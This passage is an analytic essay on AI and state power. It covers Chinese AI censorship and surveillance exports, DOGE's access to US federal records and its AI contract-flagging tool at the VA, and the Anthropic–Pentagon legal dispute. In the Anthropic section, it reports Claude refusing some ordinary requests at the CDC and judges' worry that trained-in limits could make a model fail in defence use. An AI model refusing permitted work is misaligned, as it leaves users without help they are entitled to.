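The contracts in the study end in 2019, before language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, became widely available. Since then the Chinese state has extended automated control beyond face recognition to what people write and say. The fullest account is *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) funded by the Human Rights Foundation. It draws on procurement documents, company filings and job advertisements, and includes tests of how Chinese models handle 200 politically sensitive images.

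Ryan and colleagues found that AI now does much of the work of online censorship, scanning posts and deleting banned ones within seconds. Companies still rely on human reviewers for the political and cultural judgement that the software lacks, as more than 100 job advertisements for censors showed, but the researchers expect that need to shrink.

Political demand pays for the commercial development of censorship tools, as it does for face recognition. Chinese law requires internet companies to police their own users, so there is a large market for tools that do it cheaply. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance have built such tools for themselves and sell them to smaller companies.

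China censors language models too. Under a national standard issued in 2025, a developer must reject any source of training data in which more than 5% of the material is "illegal or undesirable". Staff must check at least 4,000 items from each body of training data by hand, and at least 96% must pass. The developer must then test the model with a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 categories of risk.

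Commercial models handle Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean too poorly for reliable monitoring, and few customers would pay to improve them. The Chinese government is therefore funding models for these languages, with the stated purpose of monitoring and controlling communication in them. It is also pushing courts to use AI to recommend judgements and sentences, which Ryan and colleagues fear will make it harder for defence lawyers to appeal.

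All this is good evidence of what the state is buying and building, but it does not show how well the systems work. Nobody has yet studied language models the way Beraja and colleagues studied face recognition.

American AI companies have different evidence of the same activity, because some Chinese officials use their products. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes one banned user, probably connected to a government body, who asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The system would compare transport bookings with police records to give early warning when certain people travelled. Another user wanted promotional material for a tool to search social media for political, ethnic and religious content. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had built or used either system, and it calls its evidence a limited snapshot of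 individual users.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a later case in more detail. A user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to polish reports on "cyber special operations" against critics at home and abroad. According to OpenAI, the effort had at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. Operators filed false complaints against dissidents' accounts, forged documents and impersonated US officials. Some of the claimed successes rest on the user's own reports, which may have been written to impress a superior, but OpenAI's investigators found matching posts and hashtags online. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes another network of likely Chinese origin, which campaigned against data centres in the United States and targeted Chinese people overseas.

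OpenAI has an interest in this subject because it promotes its products as "democratic AI", but one detail of the law enforcement case is unflattering to the company. In October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the user returned with a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign.

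The operation also ran Chinese models, such as DeepSeek and Qwen, on its own computers, where no outside company could monitor it or close an account. This seriously limits Anthropic's idea that AI models could refuse to help with abuses of power as soldiers once did, because one model's refusal doesn't constrain a government that has another model that will do the work.

### Exports

Chinese companies also sell surveillance systems abroad. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) found that China exports substantially more surveillance AI than any other country. Autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import it, and more likely to import it from China, especially after unrest at home. An earlier version of the study found no such pattern in AI imports from the United States or in China's exports of other advanced technologies, so the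 pattern isn't simply a result of autocracies trading more with China.

A summary of *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* suggests that China leads because the state's demand gave Chinese firms a large home market and the state's data helped them improve their products. If that is right, this feedback loop inside China also lowers the cost of surveillance for other governments.

The imports coincide with a wider decline in the quality of the importing countries' institutions, but this does not show that the software caused it. A president who already plans to weaken the courts and jail opponents may buy cameras to help, and would have done much the same without them. Researchers would need something like the weather test for the importing countries to separate the effect of the software from the effect of such plans.

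The Chinese results may not hold in other countries either. In China, face recognition worked best alongside good cameras, and police forces took on more desk staff as they adopted it. A government that buys the software without the cameras, photographs and trained staff may get much less for its money.

### Whether AI misleads autocrats

AI may weaken autocrats in the long run. Farrell, Newman and Wallace argue in *Spirals of Delusion* that rulers who rely on it may lose touch with the countries they govern. Autocrats have trouble finding out what people think, because people are afraid to speak openly and censors delete much of what they do say. AI seems to offer a way to find out without elections or open debate, but it has to learn from what people say under the same fear and censorship. For these rulers, AI may therefore end up "reinforcing their own ideologies and fantasies", according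 to the essay, as quoted in MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization, Optimized*.

Farrell and colleagues argue that when AI is biased in a democracy, people can notice the bias and protest against it, as a group might if hiring software kept rejecting its members. In an autocracy, the people at the top may never hear of the problem.

This argument has little force against face recognition, because fear may change what people say but not their faces, and police can check whether a match is correct. The drop in unrest that Beraja and colleagues measured suggests that the software did what police wanted. The argument is much stronger against language models that monitor public opinion, because they depend on what people dare to write. China's rules on training data make the problem worse by removing much of the criticism that a model would need to recognise discontent.

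Preventing protests may also deprive leaders of information. Beraja and colleagues defend their data by citing research suggesting that news of local unrest helps the central government learn what local officials would rather hide. If the police use face recognition to stop a protest about a polluting factory, the central government may never learn about the pollution.

Repression can therefore help a ruler in the short term and lead him into mistakes later. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a theoretical paper that does not deal with AI, describes how repression makes a dictator safer for now but worse off if he later loses power, so he appoints loyal subordinates over competent ones and makes worse decisions. A badly informed ruler can still do enormous harm before he falls, and the people he watches still cannot organise against him.

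### Who can hold the police to account

Bovens's questions have clear but mostly discouraging answers here. A local police department is responsible for each system, because it chose the system, signed for it and decides how to use it. The department answers to the government and the party, and its superiors can dismiss its chief. They could punish him for abuse, but they are likely to judge him by whether he kept order, and so to reward him for preventing protest.

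The public knows a surprising amount about the purchases because the economists found the contracts in a Finance Ministry database. It knows much less about whom the police identify or what happens to them afterwards. Voters in China have no way to punish the government. In Australia, a tribunal, a court case, a class action and an election each helped hold the government to account, though slowly, and only because the government could lose and had to accept the result.

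Chinese courts have applied privacy rules to businesses. In 2020, a court in Hangzhou ordered a wildlife park to delete a visitor's facial data. But China's Personal Information Protection Law, which took effect in 2021, allows identification cameras in public places where public security requires them, and police give public security as their reason for buying them.

The remaining check is pressure from outside China. In October 2019 the US government restricted American exports to several Chinese surveillance suppliers, including Hikvision, Megvii and iFlyTek, over abuses in Xinjiang. Six years later, Ryan and colleagues still single out iFlyTek as a major supplier of language-model systems to China's police, courts and prisons. The restrictions may have made its products worse or more expensive, but they did not stop it from supplying the Chinese state.

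Such controls also restrict what Chinese companies can buy, but not what they can sell to other governments. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2024) call for careful regulation of the trade in face recognition, so that the technology can spread without helping governments become more autocratic. Democracies can set conditions for their own exporters, as Anthropic tried to do for domestic surveillance by the US government in its dispute with the Pentagon. They have far less influence over a sale between two governments that both want it.

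## The DOGE team's access to US federal data

In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a small team answering to President Donald Trump, gained access to personal records and payment systems across the US federal government. The administration ordered agencies to let the team in and replaced officials who resisted. AI played almost no part in gaining that access, but the team then used it to help decide which contracts to cancel. Unlike the Chinese police, DOGE faced independent courts, opposition legislators and a free press, so the case shows how well those checks work when a government moves quickly.

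### Who was in charge

Trump created the US DOGE Service by executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, and placed it inside the Executive Office of the President. Its stated job was to modernise federal technology. *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that the head of each agency had to set up a DOGE team and give the DOGE Service full and prompt access to all unclassified records and IT systems. The order required this only as far as the law allowed.

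It is hard to say who ran DOGE, and therefore hard to answer the first of Bovens's questions, who must answer for what the team did. CBS News' *Supreme Court takes up dispute over watchdog group's bid to access DOGE* names the billionaire Elon Musk, who left government on 30 May 2025, as DOGE's leader. But the DOGE Service also had an administrator, Amy Gleason, and the administration argues in court that the service only gives advice. Team members inside an agency usually worked there as its employees. On paper, Musk was an adviser to the president, Gleason ran an advisory body, and agency heads made the decisions.

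The DOGE team got access to personal records at the Social Security Administration (SSA) after the agency's leadership changed. The SSA oversees retirement, disability and survivor benefits for nearly 72 million people, and it holds the citizenship status, bank details, tax information and medical histories of nearly everyone in the country. *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees v. Social Security Administration*, by the appeals judges Heytens, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), recounts that DOGE staff soon asked to see these records with names attached. Career officials resisted, and some resigned. The agency's head, Michelle King, reportedly quit over the requests in February (TRT World, *US court limits Musk's DOGE access to critical data*). A new acting head then granted the access.

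So officials did refuse, consistent with the argument from cooperation, but this delayed the DOGE team's access by only a few weeks. Trump didn't have to persuade the SSA's tens of thousands of employees, because he needed only one willing person at the top and could appoint them himself.

### Which systems the team reached

DOGE's best-documented access is at the Treasury, whose Bureau of the Fiscal Service makes payments for most federal agencies, including benefits, salaries and tax refunds. Each agency decides whom to pay, but anyone who can see the bureau's systems can see much of what the government spends and who receives it. One of DOGE's two stated purposes there was to flag foreign aid payments for the State Department to review.

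GAO found that one DOGE employee could view, copy and print data in three payment systems. An administrator misread the access request, so for about a day the employee could also change payment data in one of the systems, but the auditors found no sign of changes. The employee had not completed the required security training or signed the rules on handling data, and sent unencrypted payment information to another agency's DOGE team without approval. The employee resigned on 6 February, about two weeks after starting.

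A second employee looked at systems over the shoulders of bureau staff. This left no log under the employee's own name, so officials cannot list what the employee saw. By April 2026 the employee had not replied to the auditors' request to discuss it.

About twenty DOGE staff gained access to Office of Personnel Management (OPM) systems holding records on tens of millions of past, present and would-be federal workers, according to FedScoop's *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules*. But a separate GAO audit found that DOGE staff on loan to the National Labor Relations Board did not access its IT systems between 16 April and 25 July 2025, the only period the finding covers.

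### What AI did

The clearest documented use of AI was at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for former members of the armed forces. In February 2025 Trump gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. The VA counts 76,000 contracts, far too many for its staff to read in a month. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience of government or health care, started there for DOGE on 17 March and finished the first version of a review tool on his second day, using AI to help write the code. ProPublica obtained the code and published a detailed account of how it worked:

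1. The program took roughly the first 2,500 words of each contract.
2. It passed them to an older OpenAI model, with instructions to extract details such as the contract's total value.
3. The model marked the contract "munchable", meaning that the VA could cancel it, unless it judged that the contract directly supported patient care.
4. Lavingia put the munchable contracts at the top of a list and gave the list to VA employees.

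The tool marked more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable". The opening pages of a contract contain little about the purpose of the work, and Lavingia's instructions did not explain how the VA operates or which services the law requires. ProPublica reported in a second article that the model flagged the VA's internet service and a core part of its purchasing system. It listed more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. The correct figures were available in public databases.

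Lavingia says that VA staff later corrected the errors and that no contract ended without human review. The VA says its contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times. But many employees told ProPublica that they could not see who made the final decisions. Earlier in the year, before Lavingia arrived, staff who wanted to save a contract sometimes had only a few hours and 255 characters to explain why it was essential. Nobody has shown that the same limits applied to the contracts on the AI's list, but if they did, the human review was worth little.

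The VA said it had cancelled nearly 600 contracts. ProPublica identified at least two dozen cancelled contracts that the tool had flagged, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used to develop cancer treatments. The tool may not have caused these cuts, since the VA had been cancelling contracts before the tool existed. But AI clearly reduced the number of people needed to draw up a list of contracts to cut. One engineer sorted a whole department's contracts within weeks, and no doctor or contracting specialist had to agree with his criteria first.

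In March 2025, DOGE officials also proposed that the VA merge its benefits claims work and rely more on AI. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, has gone beyond proposals, though DOGE was not responsible. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) describes a new Medicare programme that pays companies to use AI to quickly reject requests for treatment considered wasteful. Critics call it a bounty on denying care. Officials could use the same technology to approve necessary treatment faster, as Schneier and Sanders point out, so the harm depends on the policy officials choose.

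### Why joining databases matters

Officials who can combine several agencies' records have more power than those who can see only one agency's. Suppose a woman came to the United States on a student visa, stayed after it expired, and now has a job. The immigration agency knows that her visa expired, but its address for her is five years old. The tax agency knows where she lives and works, but not her immigration status. The benefits agency has her bank details. No agency could use its own records alone to establish that she overstayed, find her and cut off her income, but an official with all three sets of records could do so in minutes.

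Separate databases also limit the damage from mistakes. Suppose the woman later becomes a citizen, but nobody updates her Social Security record. That may not matter while officials use the record to calculate her pension. But if someone compares it with the voter roll, she looks like a foreigner who registered illegally. Robodebt went wrong in a similar way, because officials used annual tax figures to judge fortnightly entitlements. Even if checking the voter roll against Social Security records gave the wrong result for only one voter in a thousand, checking 150 million voters would wrongly flag 150,000 of them.

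In March 2025, a political advocacy group asked two DOGE team members at the SSA for help with voter rolls. Its stated aim was to find voter fraud and overturn election results in certain states. One of the two signed a "Voter Data Agreement" and sent it back, according to FedScoop's *DOGE likely violated order on Social Security data, court filing shows*. Luhby and Sneed (2026) reported in *DOGE shared Social Security data to unauthorized server, according to court filing* that emails suggest the group may have wanted the team to match SSA data to the rolls, but that the agency has found no evidence that anyone gave the group the data.

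An ordinary database program can join these records by matching names and numbers, without AI. Language models could make the joined records much more useful to a small team, since they can also search letters, case notes and medical files that nobody has sorted into columns. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is partly about domestic surveillance of this kind.

### The courts

Unions and a retirees' group sued the Social Security Administration in February 2025, and the case went to Judge Ellen Hollander in Maryland. The plaintiffs argued that giving DOGE the agency's records was unlawful, whatever DOGE did with them.

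| Date | Decision | DOGE's access to personal records at the SSA |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Hollander issues a temporary order | Restricted |
| April 2025 | Hollander issues an injunction, and the appeals court leaves it in force | Restricted, with narrow exceptions |
| June 2025 | The Supreme Court suspends the injunction | Allowed |
| April 2026 | The appeals court cancels the injunction | Still allowed |
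| June 2026 | Hollander refuses to withdraw an order for evidence from the government | Still allowed |

The Supreme Court's brief, unsigned order gave no reasons, and the three liberal justices dissented, according to TRT World's *US Supreme Court allows DOGE to access broad Social Security data*. The order let the access continue while the case went on, without settling whether the access was lawful. In a dispute over who may see private records, a temporary order can matter more than the final ruling, because people who have read the records will still know what they contain even if the access is later ruled unlawful.

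In January 2026 the government admitted that some of its evidence had been wrong and filed corrections. By the law professor Vladeck's count, it acknowledged six material misstatements to the court. DOGE staff had shared data through a server run by the internet company Cloudflare, which the SSA had not approved for storing its records. The agency cannot tell what they shared or whether the data are still on the server. Democracy Forward (2026), which represents the unions, says other statements were also untrue, including the claim that the team's work was directed at waste, fraud and abuse. The SSA says it believed its statements about staff training and IT safeguards when it made them and still believes them.

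Three months after these admissions, nine of the appeals court's 15 judges held that people could sue over the access even if nobody had misused or published their data. Heytens and colleagues compare the access to a psychiatrist giving a patient's private journal to the office janitor. The patient is injured even though the janitor works in the same office.

A different group of nine nevertheless voted to cancel the injunction. Three reasoned that the harm was not irreparable because the plaintiffs could later win money or an order to delete the data. The other six thought the Supreme Court had in effect already decided the question. The deletion argument looks weak after the government's admissions, since a judge cannot make officials delete data that nobody can find. Heytens called the admissions "alarming", but said an appeals court must judge an injunction on the evidence available when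 the lower court issued it. Judge Robert King, dissenting, wrote that the courts should no longer give the government "any benefit of the doubt", as quoted in MeriTalk's *Appeals Court Clears DOGE Access to SSA Data, New Privacy Concerns Mount* (2026).

The case is now back with Hollander. In April she granted the unions' broad request for evidence (Law&Crime, *Unions notch discovery win in DOGE case*), and on 26 June she refused to rescind or pause that order (Hollander, 2026). No court has yet made a final ruling on whether DOGE's access to the SSA's records was lawful.

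The plaintiffs in the OPM case have got further. In autumn 2026, more than a year and a half after the workers sued, Judge Denise Cote in New York ruled that OPM had broken the Privacy Act of 1974 by opening its records to DOGE. She found that the government had never explained why modernising computer systems required access to personal information, when earlier modernisation projects had not needed it. She has yet to decide on a remedy. By the time of the ruling, OPM had withdrawn the access and many DOGE staff had left. The temporary organisation Trump set up within the DOGE Service had ended in July, although the service itself continues.

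Courts are also deciding how much the public may learn about DOGE. A watchdog group, Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, requested DOGE's records in early 2025. The administration refused, saying freedom of information law does not cover presidential advisers. The Supreme Court has agreed to hear the dispute, probably in early 2027. FedScoop's *SSA sued by watchdog over nonresponses to DOGE-related FOIA requests* reports that another group, American Oversight, has sued the SSA for failing to produce any of the DOGE records it requested.

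### Inspectors general, whistleblowers and Congress

An inspector general investigates waste and wrongdoing inside a federal agency and reports to the agency's head and Congress. On 24 January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the VA's. In September 2025 a federal judge, Ana Reyes, ruled that he had broken the law by not giving Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons. She did not reinstate them, because he could give notice and dismiss them again. The offices still exist, and some still investigate, but their heads know that the president can remove them.

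Whistleblowers supplied much of what the public knows about DOGE's access to federal data. Charles Borges, the SSA's chief data officer, warned in August 2025 that DOGE staff had copied a database of more than 300 million people to a cloud server without adequate security. The agency denied his claim, and Borges left soon afterwards in what he called an involuntary resignation. The government's later admissions show that DOGE staff had mishandled SSA data in other ways, but they concerned a different server and don't prove his claim.

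In March, The Washington Post (2026) reported a more serious accusation from a second, anonymous whistleblower. The whistleblower alleged that a former DOGE engineer had told colleagues at his new employer, a government contractor, that he had two SSA databases and kept at least one on a thumb drive. The SSA says that it, the engineer and the contractor have all strongly denied this, according to a news report republished by the Office of Representative Larson. The SSA's inspector general opened an inquiry and passed the complaint to GAO, but the allegation remains unproven.

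Congress has mostly asked questions. Democratic senators asked the SSA's inspector general to examine Borges's claims in November 2025 and again in February 2026, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026). Two Democratic congressmen called for a criminal investigation. The most significant inquiry was a letter from the Senate Finance Committee (2026), because its Republican chairman, Mike Crapo, signed it along with the committee's senior Democrat. The SSA's commissioner, Bisignano (2026), answered two weeks later. None of this has led to a public sanction. Democrats are in the minority and cannot issue subpoenas on their own, though the November 2026 elections could change that. Similarly, in Australia, the fullest inquiry into Robodebt came only after a change of government.

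In December 2025, the SSA itself referred two possible breaches of the Hatch Act to the US Office of Special Counsel. The Act bars federal employees from using their office for election campaigning. Both possible breaches concern the advocacy group, and a referral is not a finding that anyone broke the law.

### Whether an elected president may direct the agencies as he likes

The administration has a serious defence, which is that the Constitution gives executive power to the president, the only person in the executive branch besides the vice president whom the whole country elects. If career officials can decide which of his staff may see government records, then people nobody elected can veto what voters chose. The Supreme Court has leaned towards this view of presidential power in recent interim orders, which let Trump remove members of independent agencies while lawsuits continue.

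The administration's practical case is also reasonable. Many federal computer systems are old, and agencies often cannot exchange data that would reveal fraud. An auditor cannot find pensions paid to dead people if the records omit all names. In an opinion published with the one by Heytens and colleagues, Judge Julius Richardson notes that the SSA's DOGE team had only 11 members. They joined as SSA employees, took the same privacy and ethics training as other staff, and received access that dozens of colleagues already had. The administration also argues that presidents need confidential advice, which they would lose if every watchdog group could demand their advisers' records.

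The reply from privacy law is that the president's authority over officials does not include permission to break the law. Congress passed the Privacy Act to limit what agencies may do with personal records, and the act lets an agency's own employees see a record only if they need it for their work. Fraud investigators may well need particular files, but that does not mean 11 people need everyone's. In April 2025 Judge King wrote that the team's access exceeded what "all but the few most experienced and trusted SSA employees" had, according to Bloomberg Government's *Split 4th Cir. Upholds DOGE Social Security Access Restrictions* (2025). Cote's ruling on OPM rests on the same failure to show a need.

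The separation of powers supports this reply. Congress decides what the executive may do with the records that people must give it, and the courts decide whether the executive has obeyed. If a president could ignore those limits because he won an election, he could ignore almost any law that restrains his staff for the same reason. The defence therefore supports the president's authority to direct officials, but it does not justify unlimited access to private records.

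It also relies on voters to punish a president who misuses his power, which they can do only if they know what his staff did. The public learned of the Cloudflare server about ten months after DOGE staff used it, through a lawsuit that the government had argued the unions had no right to bring.

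## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over limits on military AI

The president could replace officials who resisted him in the DOGE case, but he had no such power over Anthropic, a private company. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The administration then ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude, and the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, declared the company a risk to national security. Two federal courts have since reviewed these events and reached opposite results.

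### From the contract to the ban

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always ruled out the two uses now in dispute. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top secret work, and did not see these limits as a security problem at the time. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out this history, most of it undisputed, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

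In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. It said Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A better model could resolve the concern about reliability, but it would make the one about surveillance more serious. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

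Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that no supplier would hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later remarked that the first threat treated Claude as a danger, while the second treated it as essential to national security.

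Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred a firm that sold boots to the army from using Claude to answer customers' emails. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed such a ban.

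Agencies began cutting Anthropic off the same day. The Treasury, the State Department and even the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, removed Claude before Anthropic had a chance to respond. On 3 March Hegseth signed the formal designations. The only analysis behind them was a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, dated the day before. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

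More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic about the ban, many of them worried about being associated with the company. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026.

### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon relied on two procurement laws that let it exclude a supplier as a "supply chain risk". Congress wrote them to protect government systems from tampering. Anthropic had to fight two cases because challenges under one of the laws go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

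| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the government, 25 September 2026, by 2 to 1 |

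Lin blocked the measures before her in March and struck most of them down in August. She held that section 3252 covers covert acts, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. The Pentagon had given no reason to expect Anthropic to sabotage its own product. The law also requires the secretary to decide that nothing less drastic would work and to explain to committees of Congress which alternatives he considered, but Hegseth sent six identical notices that discussed none.

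Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic a fair hearing and punished it for its speech. But according to Mondaq, she rejected the claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional authority over procurement, because Anthropic had done too little to support it. She also stressed that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes.

In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while the case went on. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military procurement during an active conflict. In September, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the designation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

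The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under section 3252, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the opinion at length. But the majority held that Congress had written section 4713 more broadly, so a supplier without hostile motives could still be a risk.

### What "manipulate" means

The majority read "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On this reading, Anthropic's intentions don't matter. It trains Claude to decline certain tasks, which controls how the product works and may deny the Pentagon a function it wants.

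Henderson interpreted "otherwise manipulate" by looking at the terms listed before it. Courts often assume that a general term at the end of a list covers only things of the same kind as the specific ones before it. If a rule bans "knives, guns or other items" from a courtroom, it probably doesn't ban umbrellas. "Sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function" describe hostile acts, so in her view "otherwise manipulate" covers only deliberate subversion or deceit.

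The statute's wording gives the majority's reading some support. Congress put "maliciously" next to only one of the verbs, and it wrote "any person" where the older law says "an adversary". But if "manipulate" covers any design choice that denies the government a function, "maliciously" adds almost nothing, because an unwanted function introduced innocently would count anyway. The consequences also favour Henderson. The National Law Review points out that a software company could now be a supply chain risk if it can cut off a customer for not paying, or if it sends out updates. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority resolved doubts in the government's favour because national security was at stake. That approach gives the government the most freedom in cases where a supplier has the least chance of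 seeing the evidence.

### How much control Anthropic had

The two courts also differed about the technology. Lin found that the two restrictions were purely contractual, meaning that they limited what the Pentagon was allowed to do with Claude but were not trained into the model. Once Claude is running on Pentagon systems, Anthropic cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new version, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before they use it.

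Katsas thought this gave too little reassurance. The Pentagon will need new versions of the model because it cannot keep using systems "trapped in amber", and Anthropic shapes each version through training. MeriTalk reported that he concluded Anthropic was "willing and able" to enforce its contract through that training, and that a critical defence system might therefore fail to engage.

Each side could point to evidence from two incidents. In 2025 Claude refused some requests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. The majority treated such refusals as evidence of the risk. Lin noted that the agency had been using the commercial model instead of the government one, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. In the second incident, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation abroad,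 apparently the capture of Venezuela's president Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether the software would keep working. But Anthropic took no action to stop Claude's use in the operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that he did not object to it.

The majority's worry has some basis, because tests can miss behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances, but it applies to every company that trains such models. The government conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and said that a lack of trust set Anthropic apart. That is an odd way to judge trust, because a company that meant to sabotage its models would have good reason to sign the contract and say nothing, while one that states its limits openly lets the customer plan around them.

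The government's conduct also suggests it was less worried than it claimed. In April 2026, while the litigation continued, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using it.

### Whether the government punished speech

The First Amendment bars the government from punishing a company for its speech on public issues, but it does not bar the government from refusing to buy on terms the government dislikes. Both courts accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech, but they disagreed about whether the advocacy had caused the designation.

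Lin relied heavily on the government's own words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Trump had called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Michael had written in his memo that the risk grew as the company became more hostile "through the press". The same restrictions had been in place for two years without trouble, and the ban came the day after Amodei's public refusal.

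The majority in Washington thought the contract dispute fully explained the Pentagon's actions. The Pentagon had tolerated years of advocacy from Anthropic and kept negotiating after Amodei published essays calling for limits on AI. It acted only when Anthropic refused a term the Pentagon considered essential.

The order of events gives the majority some support, since Hegseth had tied his threat to the contract term before Amodei's public statement. But a buyer whose term is refused would normally end the contract and go elsewhere. The refusal doesn't explain why the president ordered the securities regulator to stop using Claude, or why Hegseth tried to stop military suppliers from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. A desire to make an example of the company explains those measures much better. Lin's case covered them and the D.C. Circuit's did not, which may partly explain why the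 two courts saw the motive differently.

The courts also disagreed about whether Anthropic should have had a hearing first. The D.C. Circuit held that any failure to give advance notice was harmless, because Anthropic later objected in writing and Hegseth rejected its objections on 3 June. But Hegseth, who was the forum for Anthropic's defence in Bovens's terms, had already announced the punishment and said on 27 February that his decision was "final".

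### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argued that Hegseth had bypassed the notice Congress required, that the ruling conflicts with earlier decisions on due process, and that the majority had ignored plain evidence of retaliation. The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026).

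The full court had not ruled by late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Both rulings stand for now. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work, but other agencies may use it, and contractors may use it for other customers. Military work can be hard to separate from civilian work in practice. Nobody yet knows, for example, whether the ban applies to a contractor's accounting software that has Claude built in when the same accountants handle both kinds of work. The National Law Review expects some contractors to drop Anthropic entirely, which would give the government part of what Hegseth demanded in his unlawful announcement.

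### What the law allows

In public, the two sides say they want much the same thing. According to WFMD, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in autonomous weapons that operate "without human involvement". If so, the restrictions would have ruled out very little that the Pentagon wanted to do. The disagreement is easier to understand if the two sides differ over what "lawful" covers.

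Purchased data is the clearest gap. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain records of a phone's past movements from a phone company. But brokers sell similar location data collected by apps, and government agencies have bought it without a warrant. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not think *Carpenter* applied to buying this data. In April 2024, the House of Representatives passed a bill to require a court order for many such purchases, but the Senate never voted on it.

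AI greatly increases what an agency can do with this data. Suppose a broker sells the locations of every phone near a protest. An analyst could follow one phone home and work out who owns it, but doing that for 10,000 phones would take a large staff. A language model connected to the right databases could produce the owners' names and addresses and a summary of each person's public posts. Each purchase might be lawful even if the result is what most people would call mass surveillance. Other laws restrict what military intelligence may collect about Americans, but they contain exceptions, and the executive branch is the first to interpret them.

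The rules on weapons are looser still. No US statute bans autonomous weapons in general. The main rule is Pentagon Directive 3000.09, whose 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each target. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before the military develops or uses them, and the laws of war still forbid attacks on civilians. But the defense secretary can rewrite the directive without asking Congress.

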